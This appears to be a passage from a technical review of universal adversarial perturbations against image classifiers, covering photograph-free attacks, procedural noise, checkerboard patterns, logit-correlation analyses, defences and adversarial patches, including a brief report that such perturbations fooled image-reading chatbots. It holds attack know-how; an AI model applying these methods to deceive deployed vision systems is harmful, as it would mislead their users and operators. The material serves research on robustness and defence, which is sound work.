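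A larger perturbation budget raises the fooling rate considerably. PSP-UAP patterns made on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 66.4% of photographs with a budget of 8, 77.6% with 10 and 94.9% with 16. JPEG compression lowered the rate on ResNet-152 from 85.7% to 58.6%.

Yan and Tian's 2025 paper, *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, describes a different attack that needs no photographs. It is based on an analysis of the network's linear and nonlinear layers using the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a layer can magnify a change in its input. The approach is somewhat similar to that of Gupta and colleagues, who computed perturbations from the weights alone.

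### Why photographs may not help on other networks

Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with SGA, a strong method that uses photographs. The table gives the result for the source network separately from the average over the other four networks.

| Source network | PSP-UAP on source | SGA on source | PSP-UAP on others | SGA on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.8% | 97.4% | 66.5% | 53.2% |
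| VGG-16 | 96.3% | 98.4% | 70.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 94.7% | 97.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.7% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.4% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Average | 90.0% | 95.9% | 70.4% | 63.9% |

SGA fools the source network more often in all five cases, but PSP-UAP transfers better to the other networks from four of the five sources. Lee and colleagues report average fooling rates over all five networks, including the source. With ResNet-152 as the source, the average is 79.3% for PSP-UAP and 74.1% for SGA. With GoogLeNet, it is 72.4% for PSP-UAP and 75.9% for SGA.

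One explanation is that perturbations optimised on photographs overfit to the source network. The optimisation uses that network's exact responses to the kind of image in the test, so it can exploit weaknesses that no other network shares. Synthetic images approximate those responses less closely. If a perturbation made from them still works on photographs, it is more likely to depend on features that most networks learn, such as responses to edges and textures.

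The two versions of AT-UAP allow a fairer comparison than PSP-UAP and SGA do, because they come from the same research group and differ less. Using photographs instead of noise raised the average fooling rate from 88.0% to 94.9% on the source networks, but only from 59.3% to 60.4% on other networks. The effect on other networks varied widely with the source. Photographs lowered the rate by 11 points for patterns made on AlexNet but raised it by 12 points for patterns made on ResNet-152. If photographs generally caused overfitting to the source, they shouldn't help transfer from ResNet-152 this much.

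PSP-UAP's advantage over SGA therefore probably has more to do with its transformations and choice of layers than with the absence of photographs. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They made perturbations on VGG-16 from jigsaw images, with and without randomly resizing δ during the optimisation. Resizing lowered the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 89.5% to 86.2%, but raised it from 38.4% to 44.3% on ResNet-152 and from 49.0% to 57.0% on GoogLeNet. The starting images were synthetic both times, so the absence of photographs does not explain this trade-off between fooling VGG-16 and fooling the other networks.

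Lee and colleagues likewise report that transformations sometimes lower the fooling rate on the source network. They didn't add their transformations to SGA, which would have tested whether training on photographs makes perturbations less effective. They also didn't compare PSP-UAP with the photograph-trained DM-UAP.

Photograph-free methods have become much better at fooling networks other than the one used to make the perturbation. The average fooling rate on other networks was 36.0% for Fast Feature Fool, 45.1% for GD-UAP with noise and 56.1% for class impressions. It was 60.0% for TRM-UAP and 70.4% for PSP-UAP, though on a slightly different set of networks.

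Transfer is much weaker when the other network has also learned a different task. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* reports results for ImageNet networks retrained on CIFAR-10, on Caltech-101 (pictures of objects in 101 categories) or on documents and pictures from cosmetics insurance claims. GD-UAP's perturbations fooled the retrained networks on 17% to 24% of images and the 2016 algorithm's on 13% to 22%, so using photographs from the original training set again gave no advantage. The networks mislabelled 8% to 15% of these images even without a perturbation, so neither attack added many errors.

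### Procedural noise

The patterns so far all come from optimisation on a network. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) instead uses procedural noise, which computer graphics artists use to draw textures such as wood, marble and clouds. Generating this noise requires no starting image, gradient or network.

Perlin noise is the best-known kind. The program lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a slope in a random direction. At every pixel, it blends the slopes of the four nearest grid points, which produces smooth hills and valleys. It can also add finer copies of the pattern for more detail. Co and colleagues passed the result through a sine function, which turns the hills into bands with many edges. They also tested Gabor noise, made of many small striped patches at random positions.

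They chose these textures because they resemble universal perturbations. They also reasoned that a network's early layers can average out pixel-to-pixel noise but not bands and edges.

The test added 1,000 Perlin patterns, 1,000 Gabor patterns and 10,000 random patterns to 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a budget of 16. The figures count every wrong label, including those on photographs that the network mislabels without an added pattern. Inception v3, a Google network, mislabels 22.3% of the unaltered photographs.

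| Pattern | Lowest error rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Random patterns barely changed the error rate, even though they shifted every colour value by the maximum allowed. The typical Perlin pattern raised the error rate by 35 points. The highest figure is less representative because it comes from the most effective of 1,000 patterns, which an attacker would need to identify by testing them on some network.

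The same patterns tended to work on every network. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on Inception v3. Photographs that were easily misclassified with one kind of noise were mostly easily misclassified with the other. Co and colleagues think the patterns exploit simple features in the early layers, where networks trained on photographs develop filters that look much like Gabor patches.

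These results are a useful baseline for photograph-free optimisation. With the same budget of 16, PSP-UAP patterns made on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3 changed Inception v3's label for 74% to 77% of photographs. The best Perlin pattern, which uses no knowledge of any network's weights, left Inception v3 wrong on 73.2%. PSP-UAP's real advantage is larger than the gap between these figures, because the Perlin figure measures errors rather than changed labels, and Co and colleagues found that pattern by testing on Inception v3 itself. Still, any strong texture might produce much of the effect that photograph-free perturbations have on networks they weren't made on.

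For about 80% of Perlin patterns, the most common label covers at most a tenth of the photographs. When one label is much more common than the others, it usually matches the pattern's texture, as "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" do. With the strongest Gabor pattern, Inception v3 gave 37.8% of the mislabelled photographs the label "window screen".

Researchers later tried other textures. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) introduces attacks based on Simplex and Worley noise, two other functions from computer graphics. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019), Tsuzuku made universal perturbations by tuning only the frequency of the noise.

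### The checkerboard

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a plain checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares, with values alternating between −ε and +ε, and horizontal and vertical stripes 2 pixels wide. Following an earlier study, they set the budget ε to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 25 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or two and a half times the standard budget.

The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks on the altered photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

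| Pattern | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

The checkerboard lowered accuracy more than an elaborate attack from the earlier study, which left an average accuracy of 31.2%. That attack trained a substitute network on a small number of images and then computed a separate perturbation for each photograph. The checkerboard's effect varied widely between networks. Accuracy fell to 2.3% on MobileNet v2 and 3.1% on VGG-19, but only to 50.5% on SENet. Blurring out fine detail in the photographs before adding the checkerboard lowered the average to 20.8%.

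Zhang and colleagues report in their supplement that most networks label the checkerboard by itself "window screen". This is sensible, since photographs of window screens contain the same kind of mesh. With a budget of 25, a person can probably also see the mesh laid over a photograph of a dog, so the wrong label is less mysterious than one caused by a faint pattern. Uniform noise mainly affects the early layers of VGG-16, while the checkerboard also changes the responses of later ones.

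Larger squares also work. With 16-pixel squares and a budget of 16, the checkerboard produced error rates of 53% to 73% on Inception v3 protected by three defences, compared with 43% to 70% for a universal perturbation designed to get past such defences. The checkerboard also roughly halved the accuracy of two object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as naming them.

### Newer and hardened networks

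Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to a network's training data so that it learns to label them correctly, is quite effective against photograph-free perturbations. Lee and colleagues tested patterns made using ResNet-152 on two networks trained this way and fooled them on 19.8% and 13.1% of photographs. TRM-UAP fooled them on 17.0% and 11.5%. For comparison, random values of the same size change roughly 10% of labels on ordinary networks.

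Procedural noise remained more effective in the tests by Co and colleagues. An adversarially trained network misclassified 45.9% of photographs with the Perlin pattern that did best on Inception v3, compared with 20.1% without it. The larger budget explains some of this difference. Co and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned little about coarse patterns, because it was trained on gradient-based attacks, which produce mostly fine-grained ones. Coarser patterns did work better on this network.

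Training on one attack's own perturbations isn't enough to stop that attack either. Mopuri and colleagues retrained a network on equal parts clean photographs and photographs perturbed by their generator. The fooling rate fell from 75.3% to 62.5%, then rose to 68.7% when they trained a new generator against the retrained network.

There are few results on more recent designs. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report making perturbations on two networks from 2022, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network with a modernised design. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly compares them with one another.

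| Source and method | Fooling rate on ConvNeXt-B | On DeiT3 | Average on the five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, TRM-UAP | 40.7% | 10.1% | 34.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, PSP-UAP | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3, TRM-UAP | 14.2% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| DeiT3, PSP-UAP | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

PSP-UAP does as well on ConvNeXt-B as on ResNet-152, so a recent network isn't necessarily hard to fool without photographs. But a pattern made on DeiT3 changes DeiT3's label for fewer than one photograph in ten, about as often as random values change the labels of older networks. The same pattern changes 43.1% of labels on the older networks, so the optimisation evidently gave it some structure.

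Lee and colleagues say the rates are low because both methods were designed for convolutional networks, whose layers the loss relies on. They add that universal perturbations made from photographs also transfer poorly to transformers, but the appendix does not test such perturbations on DeiT3. The low rates could therefore come from the synthetic starting images, the activation loss or DeiT3's own robustness.

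Attacks that use photographs can fool newer kinds of model. Xu and Tang (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed universal perturbations using public image collections and a single copy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They specified the target label in words. The perturbations succeeded up to 84% of the time against image search engines such as Google's, and up to 80% of the time against chatbots that can read images, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both since superseded.

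Noise and jigsaw images have also worked on a model that isn't a classifier. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses them to compute a perturbation that protects pictures from AI editing. The perturbation is trained to make the editing model process every protected picture as if it showed the content of one target image. White and noise images failed at a similar goal in 2020, when they were used to try to make a classifier label every photograph a sea lion. The image-protection method remained effective without real images, although training on real images can make the injected content stronger and more consistent.

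## Measurements of how image and perturbation combine

A perturbation made from a blank image can change most labels on one network and few on another, and fooling rates alone don't explain the difference. Several researchers have therefore given a classifier the photograph, the perturbation and their sum as separate inputs, to see whether its response to the sum is more like its response to the photograph or to the perturbation. Nearly all of them used perturbations made from photographs, but their results are still relevant to blank and noise images because they suggest what a perturbation needs to fool a classifier when added to a photograph.

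### The logit correlation test

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared whole lists of logits. They fed VGG-19 an input a, an input b and their sum, c = a + b, which gave three lists of 1,000 logits. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the list for each input and the list for the sum:

r(a, c) = cov(ℓ(a), ℓ(c)) / (σ(ℓ(a)) · σ(ℓ(c)))

Here ℓ(a) is the list of logits for a, cov is the covariance across the 1,000 labels, and σ is the standard deviation. The formula is the cosine from the 2021 loss, computed after subtracting each list's average. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together from label to label, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If r(a, c) is higher than r(b, c), Zhang and colleagues conclude that a contributed more to the response than b did.

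To check the method, they added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. For 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower one 0.27. For the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a new label, and the two correlations were closer together (0.63 and 0.33).

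This check used only pairs of photographs, which are about equally strong inputs, whereas a perturbation is far fainter than the photograph it is added to. The method also assumes that the logits of two unrelated inputs hardly correlate, which isn't always true. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a water tower and fed the sum to AlexNet, its logits correlated 0.92 with those of the photograph and 0.56 with those of the noise. Both correlations can be that high only if the photograph's logits and the noise's logits correlate by at least 0.19. Some labels probably get fairly high logits whatever the input, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence that an input shaped the response.

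### A lorikeet on VGG-19

In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues added six different things to a photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot. The table shows the results.

| Added to the lorikeet | Label of the sum | Correlation with the photograph | Correlation with what was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | Lorikeet | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian noise | Lorikeet | 0.97 | 0.21 |
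| Universal perturbation, no target | Yorkshire terrier | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Universal perturbation, target "sea lion" | Sea lion | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Perturbation for this photograph, no target | Macaw | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Perturbation for this photograph, target "sea lion" | Sea lion | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Adding the targeted universal perturbation removes almost all of the network's response to the bird. The logits look like those for the perturbation alone, and the network classifies the image as a sea lion with 100% confidence.

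By contrast, the untargeted perturbation made for this one photograph leaves the logits similar to those of the original lorikeet photograph and unrelated to the perturbation's own logits, yet the label changes to "macaw", another parrot. Similar perturbations change the label of a space shuttle to "airliner" on ResNet-152 and that of the water tower to "beacon" on AlexNet, and the logits again have correlations of 0.94 or more with the original photograph's. The new label is closely related to the old one each time, which suggests that the perturbation mainly reorders a few of the highest logits.

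Predicting the label from the higher correlation gives the wrong answer in these cases, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A perturbation computed for a photograph isn't independent of that photograph, so it violates an assumption of the test. The researchers think such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its own photograph, unlike a universal perturbation, which has features of its own.

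### Moving a perturbation to another photograph

If that is right, a perturbation made for one photograph should have little effect on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already tested this on CaffeNet in 2016. They computed perturbations for a randomly chosen photograph with DeepFool and with the one-step method, scaled them to various lengths and added them to the validation photographs. At the length where their universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, the single-image perturbations changed far fewer.

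They also added up the single-image perturbations for all their photographs, but the sum fell far short of 85% too. Their algorithm does better because it computes each new step with the current pattern already added to the photograph.

A perturbation made for one photograph may stop working if it is shifted slightly on that photograph. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes. They made targeted perturbations for 256 photographs and shifted each perturbation sideways or up and down. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the perturbations produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is the chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted. Park and colleagues also cut universal perturbations into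 patches and tested each patch separately. The most effective patches were the ones in which a person could most easily recognise the target, for example by the outline of a bird.

However, another of their experiments suggests that single-image perturbations do have features of their own. They gave each training photograph a random target label, added a perturbation towards that label, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture of a truck might get a faint perturbation towards "bird" and the label "bird", so only the perturbation connected the picture with its label. A new network trained on these pictures labelled 74.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they repeated the experiment with universal perturbations, the figure was only 23.2%.

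The single-image perturbations contained more information about real birds and trucks than the universal ones did. The two findings are probably compatible, because the correlation test measures one perturbation at a time, while the new network learned from a whole training set of them. A signal too weak to detect in one perturbation can add up over many. Gupta and colleagues found something similar for handwritten digits, where most single-image perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. Each perturbation may therefore have a small part that would work on other images and a larger part that is specific to its own image.

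Park and colleagues also varied the number of photographs that each perturbation had to work on. The new network's accuracy was 74.5% with one photograph, 57.4% with eight and 21.8% with 32. Requiring a perturbation to work on many photographs seems to remove most of the weak signals and leave a few strong ones.

A perturbation made on a blank image has no object to combine with, so any features must be its own. The sea lion pattern made from a white image had such features, but they almost never decided the label of a photograph. A pattern therefore transfers only if its own features are strong enough to prevail over those of the photograph.

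### Layer by layer

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, made the same kind of comparison in each layer of VGG-19, using 100 photographs. Unlike a comparison of logits, this shows where in the network the perturbation starts to dominate. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed photograph was closer to the response to the photograph alone. In the later layers, it had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the response to the universal perturbation alone. For single-image perturbations, the similarity between the responses to the perturbed photograph and to the perturbation alone was about 0 in every layer.

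In their paper on the cosine loss, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on VGG-16. They also tracked the logits during optimisation. As the fooling rate rose, the logits for the photograph plus the perturbation became more like those for the perturbation alone and less like those for the photograph alone.

Zhang and colleagues' test of GD-UAP, reported in their supplement, comes closest to a measurement on a photograph-free perturbation. The perturbation again dominated most of the later layers, but less strongly than with the cosine loss, especially in the last few. This is consistent with GD-UAP's lower fooling rates. But GD-UAP can start from a blank image, noise or photographs, and they don't specify which version they tested. Comparing all three versions would be an easy way to find the layer where a blank-start pattern loses its influence.

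### Whether photographs act as noise

From the lorikeet and similar examples, Zhang and colleagues conclude that photographs behave like noise to a universal perturbation, meaning that the photograph is about as weakly related to the final logits as Gaussian noise is when added to a photograph. In the table, the lorikeet's correlation is 0.06, lower than the noise's 0.21.

The failure of the noise-start pattern conflicts with a literal reading of this claim, and the measurements suggest a reason for the failure. Adding noise to the lorikeet barely changed the logits, and Zhang and colleagues found that noise has very little influence on the later layers. A pattern that only has to outweigh noise therefore doesn't need strong features in those layers, but a pattern optimised on photographs does. Photographs have as little influence as noise only after optimisation has made the pattern strong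 enough to outweigh them.

Noise may also be a bad starting image for a nearly opposite reason, which is that it can mask a pattern added to it. The same paper studies deep steganography, in which one network encodes a picture as a faint pattern that can be added to any cover image, and a second network recovers the picture from the result. When the hidden picture was a photograph, the average error per pixel value was 1.85 with a flat cover, 3.52 with a photograph and 98.33 with noise. Noise masks the pattern because both consist mostly of fine detail.

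If noise does the same to perturbations in a classifier's early layers, optimising a perturbation on noise would favour patterns that remain visible there, such as bold stripes. That would fit the "zebra" label that VGG-19 gave the noise-start pattern. But the steganography results come from a different kind of network, and nobody seems to have checked this in a classifier. A flat image has neither problem, but it also has no content for the perturbation to overcome.

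The claim is thus a fair description of a finished universal perturbation, but poor advice for making one.

### Brain coral

With an untargeted perturbation made using the cosine loss, VGG-16 labeled 90.1% of the validation photographs "brain coral", although the loss does not specify that label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who first described dominant labels, suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so a photograph pushed in almost any direction is likely to land in one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a label's share of the perturbed photographs is proportional to the size of its region. "Brain coral" would then fill more of the space than the other 999 labels together, and random noise should also cause most photographs to be labelled "brain coral". When they added noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels, VGG-16 labelled 50 of the 50,000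 photographs "brain coral", the same as the number of brain coral photographs in the set.

The experiments that used only one class of photographs also count against the idea that the size of the regions determines the dominant label, because the label varied with the class. In Zhang and colleagues' supplement, photographs of carbonara led to the dominant label "brain coral", quilts to "candle", accordions to "peacock" and tow trucks to "dome". Repeating a run with the same class usually gave the same label.

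These results show that "brain coral" doesn't fill most of the space around photographs. It could still be unusually easy to reach from many photographs in one particular direction, because random noise would almost never point that way. But this explanation nearly restates the phenomenon. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never claimed that shares are proportional to size.

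Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the dominant label is the one the network assigns to the perturbation itself. When they fed the perturbation alone to VGG-16, the ranking of labels by logit almost matched the ranking by average logit for the perturbed photographs. The optimisation produces this dominant label even though no target label is specified.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, reach a similar conclusion one layer earlier, for the activations that feed the last layer, called features. Their loss lowers the cosine similarity between a photograph's features with and without the perturbation. They found that the features of perturbed photographs gather around a single direction. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so photographs whose features point the same way will mostly get the same label.

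Ye and colleagues attribute this to "neural collapse", the tendency of a network's features to become nearly identical for all photographs of the same class towards the end of training. This could explain why one perturbation works on all goldfish, but not, by itself, why it also works on buses. Neural collapse also doesn't apply to a blank image, which belongs to no class.

Patterns made without photographs have so far hardly fooled transformers, but transformers in general are not immune to universal perturbations. Perturbations that Ye and colleagues made from photographs changed the labels of 83% to 93% of photographs on three DeiT models, which are from an earlier generation than the DeiT3 model that Lee and colleagues used.

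### Photographs that resist

A strong universal perturbation still leaves a few photographs with their original labels, and these are largely the same photographs from one perturbation to the next. Zhang and colleagues made five perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs. One left the labels of 1,282 of the 50,000 validation photographs unchanged and another left 1,307 unchanged, with 1,028 photographs in common. If the two sets were independent, the overlap would be about 34. A few photographs may count as unchanged only because the network already gave them the label that the perturbation most often produces, but there are far too few of these to explain the overlap.

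The overlap is smaller between networks but still far above chance. The perturbation for GoogLeNet did not change that network's classification of 4,745 photographs, and the one for ResNet-152 did not change its own network's classification of 4,890. The two sets had 2,749 photographs in common, compared with about 464 expected by chance, so something about the photographs themselves must make them resistant.

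Zhang and colleagues noticed that resistant photographs tend to have more high-frequency content, such as edges and repeating patterns. In the steganography paper, they tested a perturbation designed to make the classifier answer "red panda". It succeeded on about 40% of photographs from the most resistant classes and 100% of those from the least resistant. The resistant classes included peacocks, which have patterned feathers, and the vulnerable ones included plain white washbasins.

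The 2020 supplement examines one resistant photograph, a pineapple. Neither an untargeted universal perturbation nor one targeted at "sea lion" changed its label on VGG-19, and the sums correlated 0.96 and 0.85 with the photograph. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pineapple's unusually dominant features. The pineapple also dominated when they added a photograph of a jeep to it, with the sum correlating 0.91 with the pineapple and −0.08 with the jeep. Without this result, the explanation would be circular, because it would rest only on the perturbations' failure.

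In the steganography paper, Zhang and colleagues rank all 1,000 classes by attack success and by high-frequency content, and report a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. The ordinary cosine between two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items is about 0.75, so the figure is evidence of a link only if they subtracted the average rank first, which they don't specify.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the frequencies directly. Zhang and colleagues made hybrid images from the fine detail of one photograph and the coarse shapes of another. To a person, the hybrids look more like the coarse photograph. With one filter setting, VGG-19 correctly labelled 23.1% of the fine-detail images and 16.1% of the coarse ones when tested on them separately. It gave 16.0% of the hybrids the label of the fine-detail photograph and only 0.9% the label of the coarse one. Combining the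 images therefore reduced recognition of the coarse photograph far more than recognition of the fine-detail one.

Removing the perturbation's fine detail during optimisation lowered the fooling rate significantly, while removing much of its coarse content only lowered the rate on VGG-19 from 94.4% to 90.1%.

These findings suggest that patterns made on blank images are weaker against photographs with a lot of fine detail, such as one of a peacock, because a flat image has no detail for the pattern to overcome. Jigsaws have edges between their pieces, which may be partly why they work so much better than flat images. A blank-start pattern should also fail to fool the classifier on more photographs of textured objects than a photograph-start pattern with the same overall fooling rate, but the studies of resistant photographs didn't include blank-start patterns.

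### Correlation and cause

A high correlation between the perturbation's logits and those of the perturbed photograph doesn't prove that the perturbation's features cause the error. Something else could cause both, such as a disturbance in an early layer that wipes out the photograph's features and leaves the later layers little to respond to except the perturbation. The single-image perturbations also show that a network's prediction can change without this correlation.

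In the paper on the cosine loss, Zhang and colleagues also tried pulling the logits towards those of the perturbation alone, instead of pushing them away from those of the clean photograph. The two versions were about equal on GoogLeNet (90.7% when pulling and 90.5% when pushing), but pulling was worse on VGG-19 (91.1% against 96.4%) and on ResNet-152 (80.2% against 90.2%). Using both losses together was also worse than pushing alone. Pulling optimises dominance directly, so it should have worked at least as well as pushing if dominance were all that mattered. Dominance is therefore more likely a by-product of a successful attack than sufficient to produce one.

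### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity is spread over the units of a layer. They apply softmax to the layer's activations and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is each unit's share of the total. For four units with equal shares, H is 1.39. If one unit has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is only 0.17.

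In the early layers, photographs had similar entropy with and without a targeted universal perturbation. In the deep layers, the perturbed photographs had clearly lower entropy, and the perturbation alone had lower entropy than clean photographs. Sun and colleagues infer that a few strong features from the perturbation dominate the decision, which is consistent with the logit correlations.

Sun and colleagues' appendix shows that these perturbations commonly lower entropy but don't need to do so to work. On ResNet-50, clean photographs had an entropy of 7.1. An ordinary targeted perturbation lowered it to 5.62 and moved 76.4% of photographs to the target label. When they added a term to the attack's loss to keep the entropy high, the entropy of the perturbed photographs stayed at 7.07, and the attack still succeeded on 75.9%.

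The defence is still useful. It changes clean photographs slightly so that they produce low entropy in a deep layer, then trains the network to label them correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and no universal perturbations. Over seven networks, the average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by about two percentage points. The defence also stopped the attack that keeps entropy high, so the training must correct more than the entropy. New perturbations computed for the repaired networks were more successful, with an average success rate of 23.6% over six of them.

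Sun and colleagues didn't test the defence on any photograph-free perturbation. They used five attacks, including SGA and the 2020 sea lion method, and assumed that the attacker has clean images. The defence is weaker against untargeted attacks. It lowered their average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but on VGG-19 only from 94.3% to 55.9%. On that network, the entropy of photographs with untargeted perturbations wasn't clearly separated from that of clean ones. Most photograph-free methods are untargeted, so these untargeted results are probably the better guide to how well the defence would work against a pattern made from a blank image, though such a pattern would usually have a lower fooling rate even without the defence.

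## Large patterns and tests through a camera

Most of the experiments so far add a faint pattern to an image file. If there is no limit on how much the pattern can change the image, it is easy to make a classifier give almost any chosen label to a nearly empty image. Getting that label for a photograph is much harder, and using a camera adds further difficulties.

### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images by evolution, which uses a network's outputs but not its gradients. For each label, their program stores the image that has received the network's highest confidence so far. It repeatedly picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs it through the network. The mutant replaces the stored image for any label in which it receives higher confidence.

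"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" describes two ways of encoding evolved images. In the direct encoding, every pixel starts as random noise and mutates independently, so the results look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. Mutations change this network, so one mutation can alter the whole picture, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. AlexNet's median confidence in the patterned images was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. For static it was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 labels reached 99%. The paper also describes images made by gradient ascent, which started from the nearly blank ImageNet average and raised one label's probability until it reached 99.99%.

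*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on newer networks and added a simpler method that starts from a black image. This method replaces one randomly chosen colour value with a random one and keeps the change only if the network's confidence in the target label rises. The table shows the median confidence over ImageNet's 1,000 labels. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

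| Method | Tries per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Evolved patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Evolved static | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Evolved static | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF, from black | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

Static did badly in 2014 mainly because the search stopped too early. The SPOOF images also remain almost entirely black, since the method typically changed 1.3% to 3.6% of the image, depending on the network. An attack can therefore start from a blank image and still get a chosen label, as long as the image contains nothing else.

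Some fooling images also work on other networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one network and tested them on another with the same design and training data but different initial weights. The second network gave the same label to 64% of the ImageNet patterns, though both networks had at least 99% confidence on only 6%. Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Chance agreement would be around 0.1%. These tests measured transfer between models and did not use photographs.

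They also tried to teach networks to recognise fooling images. They added 9,000 of them to ImageNet's training set under a 1,001st label and trained a new network. Images evolved to fool this network reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. The same approach failed on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. The new ImageNet network may have learned the style of the images rather than their lack of content, since it gave the "fooling image" label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had evolved with the same encoding.

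Retraining helped much less in the 2025 experiments. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet on fooling images, its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. They adjusted an existing network instead of training a new one, which may explain the difference. SPOOF still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks, but with three times as many tries per label.

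### From an empty image to a photograph

Confidence describes how far one logit leads the others on a particular image. Suppose a fooling image has a "starfish" logit of 17 and logits of 0 for the other 999 labels, which softmax converts to a confidence of over 99.99%. Suppose also that a photograph of a bus has a "bus" logit of 25 and a "starfish" logit of 0. In a linear classifier without constants, an equal blend of the two images has the average of their logits, which is 12.5 for "bus" and 8.5 for "starfish". The classifier still labels the blend "bus", despite its high confidence in "starfish" on the fooling image alone.

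A perturbation budget makes this much worse. If the fooling image's largest value is 200 and the attacker scales it down to fit a budget of 10, its "starfish" logit shrinks to 0.85, while the bus photograph keeps its logit of 25. In a deep network, the photograph may also switch off units that would have carried part of the remaining signal. Even two ordinary photographs interfere with each other, as the summed pairs on VGG-19 showed.

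Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested blending directly in *SPOOK*. They used CLIP and DINOv3, which turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for images with similar content. Starting from a white image, they made SPOOF-style edits to bring its embedding closer to a chosen target, such as the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". With CLIP, they changed only 0.29% of the colour values on average, and the intended caption came first out of 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The edited images matched their captions better than real photographs did (average cosine similarity 0.33, compared with 0.27). With DINOv3, which has no captions, the intended class came first in 85.8% of cases.

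They then blended each edited image with a clean photograph of its own target, in varying proportions. The similarity to the target often dropped sharply along the way, sometimes below that of either image alone, even though the photograph showed the target. Some of the drop may have occurred because the edited image is nearly all white, so blending washes out the photograph. An additive perturbation leaves the photograph at full contrast. The experiment therefore shows that the match is fragile, but it doesn't measure how the dots would perform as a perturbation.

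A fooling image pasted onto a photograph must work at a smaller size and with other objects around it. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger and colleagues (2023) found that images that match many captions at once get their high scores from information all over the image, and that these scores are quite sensitive to covering or cropping parts of it. A piece of such an image may not keep the effect of the whole.

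### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch replaces part of a photograph, and the attacker can choose its pixels freely. The attacker optimises the patch to work in that position from the start. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, maximise

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A pastes patch p onto photograph x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations. Averaging over photographs should make the patch work whatever the scene contains.

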